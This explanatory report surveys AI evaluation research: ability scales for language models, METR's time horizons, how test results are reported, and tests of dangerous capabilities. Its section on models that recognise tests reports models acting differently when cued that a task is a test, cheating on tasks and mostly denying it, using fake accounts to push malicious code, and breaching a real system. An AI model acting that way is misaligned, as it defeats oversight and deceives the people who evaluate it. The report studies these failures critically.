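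Competitors can agree on this because much safety research takes away little or none of their advantage. A Chinese company that learns how to stop its agents from deleting files does not make an American company less safe. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a tool that helps defenders find and fix flaws may also help attackers. The contributors limited their claim to research outside sensitive intellectual property.

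They also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. The Singapore Consensus creates no such incentives and binds no company or state. Its contributors took part as individuals, though some worked for public bodies in Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and others for a research academy under China's industry ministry. None were listed as working for the US government.

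Official talks between the two countries have been much narrower. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is close to what Avin and Amadae had recommended, but it includes no way to verify compliance. It also does not cover the warning and intelligence systems that could mislead the person making the decision.

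Extending cooperation has been difficult in late 2026. The American rule of 16 November on overseas data centres was another attempt to deny China computing power, and it gives Chinese officials little reason to open their own data centres to inspectors. The scientists in Singapore had urged the leaders of the main AI powers, who were due to meet during the year, to agree on sharing information and research. The two governments could reasonably begin by sharing reports of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks, since neither would have to reveal its models or admit inspectors. Even then, each would have to trust the other not to use the reports to plan its own attacks.

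## How should the capabilities of an AI system be measured?

Compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, which gives regulators and auditors more reason to measure its abilities directly. José Hernández-Orallo, John Burden, the Cambridge psychologist Lucy Cheke and their colleagues, several of them at CFI, think the usual average score is the wrong measure. They would instead estimate, for each of several abilities, how demanding a task a system can manage. Their method predicts success on unfamiliar questions better than the alternatives they compared it with. They tested it on written questions and on models released by early 2025, so it is still unclear how well it would work for agents that carry out long tasks.

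### Why an average score predicts so little

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and developers usually report the share their system gets right. That share depends on the items as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that averaged 79.8% on problems from an American school mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure would have to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest, and could say even less about how the model would do in chemistry.

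Research groups also compete for the best score on benchmarks. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) analysed around 2,000 results from 25 popular benchmarks on the website Papers With Code, and grouped the researchers and institutions behind the results into communities. Communities that kept working on a benchmark and drew on several institutions were more likely to improve on the best score. The finding applies only to those 25 benchmarks, but it suggests one reason to distrust a rising average. A group that works on the same items for years may improve its systems' scores on those items without making the systems much better at anything else.

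### A curve instead of an average

Psychologists have long had to compare people who sat different exams. Item response theory, a method from psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities), does this by placing a person's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the ability, d is the demand of the item, and a is how sharply success falls as demand rises. When ability equals demand, the chance is one half.

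Suppose a system has an ability θ of 3.2, an item has a demand d of 4, and the slope a is 2. Then a(θ − d) = 2 × (3.2 − 4) = −1.6, and the probability of success is P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.6</sup>), or about 0.17. On an item with a demand of 2, the same system would succeed about 92% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to two invented systems. The test has equal numbers of items at five levels of demand.

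| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 4, a = 2) | 100% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 70% |
| B (θ = 5.3, a = 0.4) | 85% | 79% | 72% | 63% | 53% | 70% |

Both systems average 70%, but on a test of only level 5 items, A would score 12% and B 53%. Someone who needs simple work done reliably should still choose A, because B fails about one in seven of the easiest items. A researcher needs the result for each item, not just the average, to draw these curves.

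Psychologists who use item response theory usually work out an item's difficulty from the results of the people who tried it. This is reasonable for humans, whose abilities change slowly as a population, but the Cambridge group departed from it because developers replace AI models every few months.

Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together, has the same weakness. The ADeLe Team, which developed the general scales, points out that one such study of language models found three underlying abilities, another found one, and a similar analysis by Epoch AI found two. The analysis misses any ability that all current models have, or that none has, because it cannot explain differences between them. The team therefore defines an item's demands in advance, without reference to which systems have tried it.

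### How general is a system?

System A in the table is weaker than B on the hardest items but more general, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines the term. No agent with a limited brain or computer can do everything, so an agent counts as general if it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. The term has the same meaning in Burden and Hernández-Orallo's simulated grids.

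Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality separately in humans, other animals and AI systems. They found that a very specialised agent can be highly capable and that a general one can be weak. This distinction is useful in the debate about AGI, where people often treat a higher score as a sign of greater generality.

How capable an AI system appears depends heavily on how researchers define difficulty. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers, which most people find hard, but cannot answer a question that a small child could. Its behaviour looks erratic on a single scale based on what people find difficult, but is completely regular when arithmetic and language have separate scales. This is a good argument for measuring several abilities separately.

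### Finding the ability behind a failure

The group also drew on research on animals, which cannot explain their answers, so experimenters vary the task and watch how the animals' behaviour changes. In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo had argued for evaluating natural and artificial intelligence together. Animal-AI puts this into practice with a simulated arena where a program moves around looking for food, in tests adapted from experiments on animals.

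*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates several abilities at once, including object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. An agent that fails to fetch food from behind a wall may lack object permanence, or it may be bad at steering round walls. Its results on other tasks can help tell these explanations apart.

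Suppose an agent fetches food from behind a transparent wall 90% of the time, but succeeds in only two of ten trials when the wall is opaque. The chance of exactly two successes would be about 1 in 2.7 million if hiding the food made no difference, but about 30% if hiding it cut the agent's success rate to 20%. Both walls require the same steering, so poor steering is very unlikely to explain the drop.

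Real tasks vary in many ways at once, so the group built "measurement layouts", networks of probabilities that link the features of each task to the agent's abilities and results. A computer then infers the agent's most likely abilities from its results. Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics competition and on 30 synthetic agents in a set of object permanence tests. Synthetic agents are a useful check because their designers know their abilities.

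The method explains failures well, but experts have to design each network and label every task by hand, which Zhou and colleagues considered the main obstacle to using it widely. It suits an arena with a few dozen kinds of task much better than a language model that people may ask about anything.

### Knowing when a system will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out the purpose of this work and proposed predictability as its own research field. It treated predictability as closely related to, but distinct from, safety, explainability and control, and argued that it should take priority over performance.

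Suppose one system gets 90 of 100 tasks right, but nobody can tell in advance which ten it will get wrong. Another gets only 80 right, but a reliable predictor identifies the 20 failures beforehand. The second system's owner can give those 20 tasks to a person and have no errors, while the first system's owner must check all 100 or accept ten mistakes. In hospitals or courts, the less accurate system could easily be the better purchase.

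*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* set out a research programme but did not show that such predictors were possible. It suggested training them with machine learning on the growing stock of test results and human feedback. The group calls such a predictor an assessor, a separate model that estimates the chance that an AI system will succeed on a given item, before the system tries it.

### Eighteen scales for language models

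The most ambitious study, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), combined these ideas. It appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. It covers 15 language models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

They rated every item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. A nineteenth figure, which is not a demand on ability, records how hard the answer is to guess.

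Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. The levels correspond roughly to how few people can solve an item. About one person in 10 can solve a level 2 item, one in 100 a level 3 item, and one in 10,000 a level 5 item. The formal definition in *Nature* sets an item's level at the "highest" number *l* for which at least 95% of groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would include someone who succeeds. "Highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", since a bigger group is always more likely to include such a person.

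GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated each test item with a whole number on each scale, using a written guide with three example items per level. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than the researchers could have made themselves, since they usually needed between half an hour and an hour to rate 50 items on a single scale.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the group keeps only the items rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. It calculates the model's success rate at each level and fits a curve like the ones in the table above. The ability is the area under the curve, which is normally close to the level where the model succeeds half the time.

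Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that adding 500 copies of each level 5 item would lower the model's average score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

A system's levels on the 18 abilities form a profile that can explain individual failures. In a simplified example with four abilities, a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and improving the other three would not help.

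The profiles also help clarify the debate over whether language models can reason. One fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on one "reasoning" benchmark and 13.3% on another. The easier benchmark typically required level 2 or less on the reasoning scales, and the harder one required around level 4 and sometimes 5. The model's abilities on these scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. It scored 59.1% on a third benchmark, GPQA, partly because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the model reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all, depending on which one they chose.

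Most models' knowledge depended on their size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, working with quantities and picking out relevant information. These models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 items tested that.

### Do benchmarks test what they claim to?

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check the benchmarks themselves, setting two conditions. The items' demands on the ability that the benchmark claims to test should have a mean level of at least 2 and vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1. The mean demand on every other ability should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

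A civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning depended more on knowledge of the applied and social sciences. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, differed mostly in how much attention it took to find the right details in a patient's notes.

The group chose the thresholds itself, and the second is strict. Doctors who calculate a dose do have to find the figures in the notes, so a hospital may want a test that combines finding and calculating. The criticism is much stronger when a developer cites the score as evidence of one ability.

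### How well the scales predict success

The group trained an assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and its only input was the 19 figures for each item. The group compared these assessors with two that used the text of the questions. One was a language model with extra training for the task, and the other used word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers.

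The next table gives each assessor's average score, weighted towards the more accurate models. The score is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to an item the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Items to predict | 19 ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
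| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have a clear advantage over the trained language model on unfamiliar benchmarks, which matter more to a user with a new problem, but none on familiar tasks. They also take much less computation to use. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training an assessor took four seconds on a laptop processor, while the language model needed 300 hours on a specialised chip.

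Some simpler methods came fairly close. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. An assessor that used only this rating scored about 0.70 on both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar benchmarks. The 18 scales add about 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, a modest gain. Their greater advantage is that they can suggest why a model will fail.

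Another assessor predicted a model's success using only how unusual, long and guessable each question was. It scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, so much of a model's success there could be predicted without knowing what ability a question tested. Its score fell to 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Reasoning models were harder to predict on unfamiliar benchmarks. The prediction score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar ones for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The group attributes this to a shortage of very hard items. The method may therefore be less useful for newer models, which are likely to have more in common with o1.

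Microsoft's announcement *ADeLe* states that the method of the same name predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the score of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The announcements also credit different institutions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the University of Cambridge led the study. Microsoft credits the work to its own researchers with Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and leaves Cambridge out. Lexin Zhou, the first author, listed all four institutions in the supplement. Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo took part as members of CFI, and no author listed CSER.

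Other researchers can use the scales without running the full set of items. The group found that a reduced set of 6,179 items gave nearly the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test items and so save computing power.

### Do scales made for people fit machines?

One objection is that the scales come from human psychology and education, so they may miss what makes a task hard for a language model, such as the wording of the question. According to the supplement, a model can give different answers to two very similar phrasings that would normally get the same ratings.

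Zhou and colleagues reply that they do not assume that people and machines have the same structure of abilities. They give two abilities separate scales if they can think of many tasks that need one and not the other. They also judge the scales by whether they predict results, which is a fair test, and most of the scales pass it. For 17 of the 18 scales, models did worse as the demand rose when the group looked only at items where that scale had the highest rating.

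The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, where a higher rating did not mean a lower chance of success. The group attributes this to the benchmarks having few demanding items of this kind. Alternatively, people and language models may find different spatial problems hard. These data can't settle which explanation is right.

The levels have never been checked against a large sample of people. The group based them on education statistics and extended the same rule of thumb to other abilities. It also intends a level 6 item to be twice as demanding as a level 3 item. Under its rule, about one person in 100 can solve the level 3 item and one in 100,000 can solve the level 6 item, so "twice" is a convention of the scale rather than an observation.

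### When the rater is wrong

GPT-4o's ratings contain errors. To find out how many, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each one, and discussed their larger disagreements. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. But all five had co-written the paper, and they reported tiredness, gaps in their knowledge and cultural differences.

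People and GPT-4o can also make the same mistake when rating questions. Both rated a multiple-choice question about how to serve legal papers on a university at the top level for social science knowledge, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. Only about one person in 10,000 should be able to answer a question at that level, but the United States has more than a million lawyers, roughly one for every 260 people, so the rating looks too high.

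Such errors seem to have a limited effect on the predictions. When DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, rated the items instead of GPT-4o, the assessors' scores were almost the same. A much smaller Llama model was a worse rater, and the score on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 0.75 to 0.71. GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 models to predict even when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so its role as the original rater does not explain that result.

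### Running out of scale

A more serious problem is that models are becoming too capable for the scales to measure. The best of the 15 still solved a good share of level 5 items, so the data did not show the upper limit of their abilities. To complete the curves, the group assumed that every model would fail at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight in the calculation. An ability score of 6 or 7 therefore depends on that assumption as well as on test results.

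Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder items and a second rating guide. Raters would use this guide only for items already at level 5 or above, to sort them into levels from 5 to 10 and beyond. That would leave the older ratings unchanged. But only about one person in a billion could solve a level 10 item, or about eight people in the world. The scale stops working at around level 11 because there are not enough people. It also cannot assign a level to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, so the group will eventually need a standard that does not depend on human success.

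Raters' own abilities may also limit how accurately they can rate questions. The researchers had trouble rating questions outside their own expertise, and GPT-4o may misjudge problems that it cannot solve.

### Long tasks and time horizons

Most test items were questions with short answers that another program could mark. The group left out tasks that needed long written answers or had several right answers, so the test excludes much of what people now ask agents to do.

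A task can be harder simply because it is longer. If a model gets a simple sum right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although none of them requires better arithmetic. One of the 18 scales, Volume, accounts for this. It rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the task, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount.

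The evaluator METR bases its best-known measure on task length alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This corresponds to ability in the formula above, with demand measured by the logarithm of task length. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and the slope is 1 per doubling of task length, it has a 73% chance of finishing a 13.5-hour task and a 27% chance of finishing a 54-hour task.

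The ADeLe Team notes that METR published its measure a few weeks after the 2025 preprint, and that METR measured how long people took, whereas the preprint estimated this. The team argues that one dimension explains and predicts much less than 18 dimensions do. The team has an interest in that conclusion, but its results support it for short questions, where assessors that used all the scales did better than those that used only a few.

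METR's advantage is that it has kept up with the technology. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had reached about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version of ADeLe.

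METR's figure is the better guide to how fast agents are improving at software. It is of little help to a law firm, because a model that can finish a day's programming may still fail at an hour of legal research. The figure also depends on human performance, as the general scales do. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and timing people becomes expensive when each task takes days.

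The two methods could be combined by rating METR's tasks on the other 17 scales. This would show whether those ratings help explain why an agent finishes one ten-hour task but fails another.

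## What is wrong with the way AI test results are reported?

Most published AI test results are averages, which can hide serious failures. Other researchers usually lack the item-by-item records they would need to find those failures. Publishing the records would help more with ordinary tests of ability than with safety tests, because some models can now detect when they are being tested.

### What an average hides

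Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues described the problem in a 2023 *Science* paper, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. Ryan Burnell was at CFI, and two of his 15 co-authors, Burden and Hernández-Orallo, listed CSER among their affiliations.

Their main example is software that labels faces as male or female. It was right 90% of the time overall, but it mislabeled 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If 250 of 1,000 test faces belonged to darker-skinned women, about 86 of the software's 100 mistakes would be on those faces and only 14 on the other 750. If the test included just 50 darker-skinned women and the error rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to 96.5% without any improvement in the software.

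An average also gives each task a weight, often without anyone thinking about it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives understanding sport the same weight as reasoning about causes. The choice of weights can change which system comes first, as *Rigor in AI* (2025) explains for software that recommends products. Suppose one customer has rated 90 films and another has rated 10. System X predicts 80% of the first customer's ratings and 40% of the second's, while system Y predicts 75% and 70%. X wins by 76% to 74.5% if each rating counts equally, but Y wins by 72.5% to 60% if each customer does.

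Detailed results can also show that a system succeeds for the wrong reason. One program seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but relied on the background or on watermarks naming the picture's source. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists, but the individual cases would give it a reason to use both the radiologists and the AI.

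### Results for every item

Burnell and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Report results separately for features of the items that may affect success, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
- Release every recorded result for each system on each item, such as whether it succeeded and how long it took.
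- Release information about each item, including the correct answer and the labels.

The third recommendation is to report instance-level results. These let outsiders ask questions the original researchers never considered, and they make comparisons more precise. Suppose one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 91. Going by the totals alone, we would expect a gap at least that large between equally good models about 9% of the time. If the records show that the second model correctly answered every question the first did, plus eight more, the chance of such a one-sided result falls to 1 in 128.

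Breaking results down by subgroup can also mislead. A researcher who checks 20 subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Burnell and colleagues therefore advised researchers to choose the important features in advance where possible and to correct for the number of comparisons.

They reported that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully released their results, though that figure came from a 2018 study and was already old in 2023. They wanted journals and funders to require results for each test item, and proposed giving each set of results an identifier so that its creators would get credit when others used it. In Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, co-author Melanie Mitchell acknowledged that changing publication practices would not be enough, because companies do so much of the development. She suggested that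 the next step might be regulatory approval, like that for medical products.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

An accuracy score also counts a refusal and a wrong answer as the same failure. A refusal usually does less harm, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues counted the two separately in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). The work came mainly from the Universitat Politècnica de València, with Hernández-Orallo as last author.

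They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. Some were raw models and others were trained further to follow instructions. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and rearranged information such as timetables. The researchers used 15 wordings for each set of tasks. They also asked people how difficult the questions were and whether the models' answers were correct.

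Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers but still failed some easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions, after allowing for guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium or hard questions. It almost never avoided a question, so when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer.

Accuracy can rise even when a model gives more wrong answers. In an invented example, an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one answers 70 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. Accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points, but a user who relies on every answer now receives 28 false ones instead of 20.

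People often accepted the models' wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. They checked answers reliably only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Zhou and colleagues used "less reliable" in the title to mean that errors did not follow a pattern users could work around. The newer models were still right more often and less sensitive to wording. Many of the raw models' "avoidant" responses were irrelevant text, so having fewer of them did not always mean that the newer models were less cautious.

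These results are now dated. The study left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning methods, and later studies used different tests, so they do not show directly whether the pattern has ended. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five recent models got nearly every question right, and their errors were concentrated in questions about probability and about knowledge that is still changing. Those errors are more predictable, but the test covered only multiple-choice questions in one subject. In *Beyond accuracy*, a less reassuring study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, several models were flawless on one run and failed completely on another, so a test that used only the flawless run would have ranked them among the best.

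### Six traditions of testing

Evaluators who use the same words may be trying to find out different things. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six traditions. All four authors were at CFI.

| Tradition | Share of papers | What evaluators do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% | Compare systems on the same items | How a system does on other items |
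| Exploratory | 14% | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | The overall picture, since each study is narrow |
| Construct-oriented | 12% | Infer underlying abilities from results | Traits that theories of human psychology don't cover |
| Evals | 10% | Search for unsafe behaviour, often with red teams | Dangers that nobody managed to trigger |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 8% | Seek guarantees about the worst behaviour | General-purpose models, which people understand too poorly to guarantee |
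| Real-world impact | 3% | Measure what happens when people use AI | The newest systems, because trials are slow |

The shares total more than 100% because a few papers belong to two traditions. Burden and colleagues chose papers partly for their variety, so the percentages describe their sample better than they describe the field. The 18 ability scales belong to the construct-oriented tradition.

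The differences matter in law because the EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying its risks. A regulator that asks for an evaluation might therefore receive an average benchmark score when it needed a search for dangerous behaviour. Leading developers already combine these two traditions, but other combinations are rare. For instance, a real-world trial could show whether a model that does well on medical questions helps doctors.

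### Tests of dangerous abilities

Safety decisions often depend on rare failures, which are especially easy to miss in averages. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests will still help with 1,000 out of every million.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test for such decisions. Google DeepMind led the work, and Avin was the only author still at Cambridge.

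A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do things such as exploit software flaws, deceive people, help build a weapon or copy itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation tests whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. A model may pass an alignment evaluation and still be dangerous if a criminal uses it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were wrong.

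Under the proposal, test results would guide a model's development from the beginning. A developer would test smaller models before a large training run and repeat the tests during the run. If a model became worryingly good at cyberattacks, the developer could pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests. The developer would then release the model gradually, watch how people used it and test it again after important updates.

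The results would also determine how tightly a model is secured. A dangerous model would need protection from theft, limits on its own access to networks, and approval from two people for any change to the systems that run it. Finally, the developer would report worrying results to other companies and to regulators.

This sequence is sensible, but it does not specify how bad a result must be before a developer stops. The company scaling policies that followed set such limits, usually at levels the companies chose themselves. *ANCHOR* (2026) says that tests of dangerous capabilities had become central to the study of catastrophic risk by 2026, and cites research that found 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves.

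A test result with no failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might deliberately behave well during an evaluation. They listed the ability to tell tests from real use as a dangerous capability.

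In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the Chinese news site ifeng summarised. This does not show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. To interpret the figure, evaluators would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If that were also 96%, the suspicion would not help the model distinguish tests from real use.

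Anthropic's own measure is closer to what evaluators need. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, Cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

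A small experiment suggests that signs of a test can change a model's behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting shortcut. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice called it very tentative, but it makes the right comparison, between the same model's behaviour on the same task with and without a sign that it is a test.

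Other companies' models also recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

This makes improvements hard to interpret. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

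Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advised evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. This is good advice, because a model that attacks whenever it wrongly concludes that nobody is real is dangerous whatever its motives.

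### Do developers publish results for each item?

Reporting is still poor, although the evidence does not show exactly how many developers publish results for individual test items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and describes systematic gaps in what evaluators report. Some records are shared only with selected outsiders. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts of cybersecurity tests for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these transcripts included a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system. The incident had happened in January, so preparing the records for an outsider helped the company find a failure it had overlooked for months.

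Records of what a model did also help to show whether its score is genuine. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The four main reasons for withholding results come mostly from evaluators and academics, though staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the 2023 paper on extreme risks.

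Contamination is the most familiar problem. Once test questions are public, they may end up in a later model's training data, and the model can then score well without having the ability being tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluation bodies, recommends keeping a large part of each test set private, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar training material.

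Some test material is itself hazardous. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may need detailed questions and answers about how to make one, and a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would help others repeat them.

Shevlane and colleagues also feared that a developer who saw test results for a rival's unreleased model might rush its own model out and spend less time on safety. They suggested that companies report only when a model passes a high threshold of dangerous ability, and wait until release to share more.

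The last reason is that someone has to clean, document and maintain the records, and Burnell and colleagues found that researchers had little incentive to do so. They also found that many researchers feared others would discover flaws in their systems, though for the public that is a reason to publish. There can also be far too many records for people to check by hand for private or dangerous material. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents.

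Contamination and hazardous content are good reasons to keep test questions and answers secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the scores. A developer could number each item, label its subject and difficulty, and publish whether the model succeeded on it. Outsiders could then look for weak spots and compare models, but they could not judge the quality of the questions. So that the questions can still be checked, the AAIMES Network suggests giving trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, more detail than the public.

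## What influence has the research had, and how independent is it?

Researchers at CSER and CFI have had good access to officials in Britain, the EU and the UN, but there is evidence in only a few cases that their advice changed a decision. The clearest case involves a British advisory body on data and AI. EU legislators mostly rejected the group's main recommendation. Several of the best-known reports had authors who worked at AI companies. This may have made the reports' recommendations milder, but the programme has still criticised those companies.

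### What counts as evidence

A law may contain something like a researcher's earlier recommendation to the government without having been influenced by it. Officials may have already planned the measure, someone else may have asked for it too, or the researcher and the officials may have taken it from the same older source. The case for influence is stronger if the text changed after the advice arrived, and stronger still if an official who worked on it credits the researcher.

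Cambridge has formally claimed that the centre's research has had influence. British universities write "impact case studies" for the Research Excellence Framework, in which experts assess the quality of university research (RAND Europe, 2023). A good result brings a university money and prestige, so it has a reason to claim as much influence as it can.

The best-supported claim of influence is in the University of Cambridge's case study on CFI, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*. Huw Price suggested a governance body for AI to a House of Commons committee, which agreed with him in its 2016 report and recommended a standing commission. The government later created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Cora Govett, a senior official in the department responsible, wrote that Stephen Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. The university acknowledged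 that many other organisations had lobbied for such a body, but both Parliament's records and an official who was there name the researchers.

The same case study claims influence on the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI had attended a CFI workshop that February, and its Charter warned against competitive races, as CFI's researchers had. The supporting evidence is a link to the Charter, which shows that OpenAI and CFI agreed about races but not that OpenAI got the idea from CFI.

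The claim about Europe is weaker still. In *Existential Risk*, its case study on CSER, the University of Cambridge claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI. It attributed this to two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group, and supported the claim with a copy of the advice, which proves only that CSER sent it. In 2021 the researchers mentioned two earlier submissions to the EU, one on the expert group's draft guidelines and one on the White Paper. If those are the two in the case study, the second cannot have influenced the White Paper, because the researchers wrote it four months after the Commission published the paper.

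### Advice to the UN and Parliament

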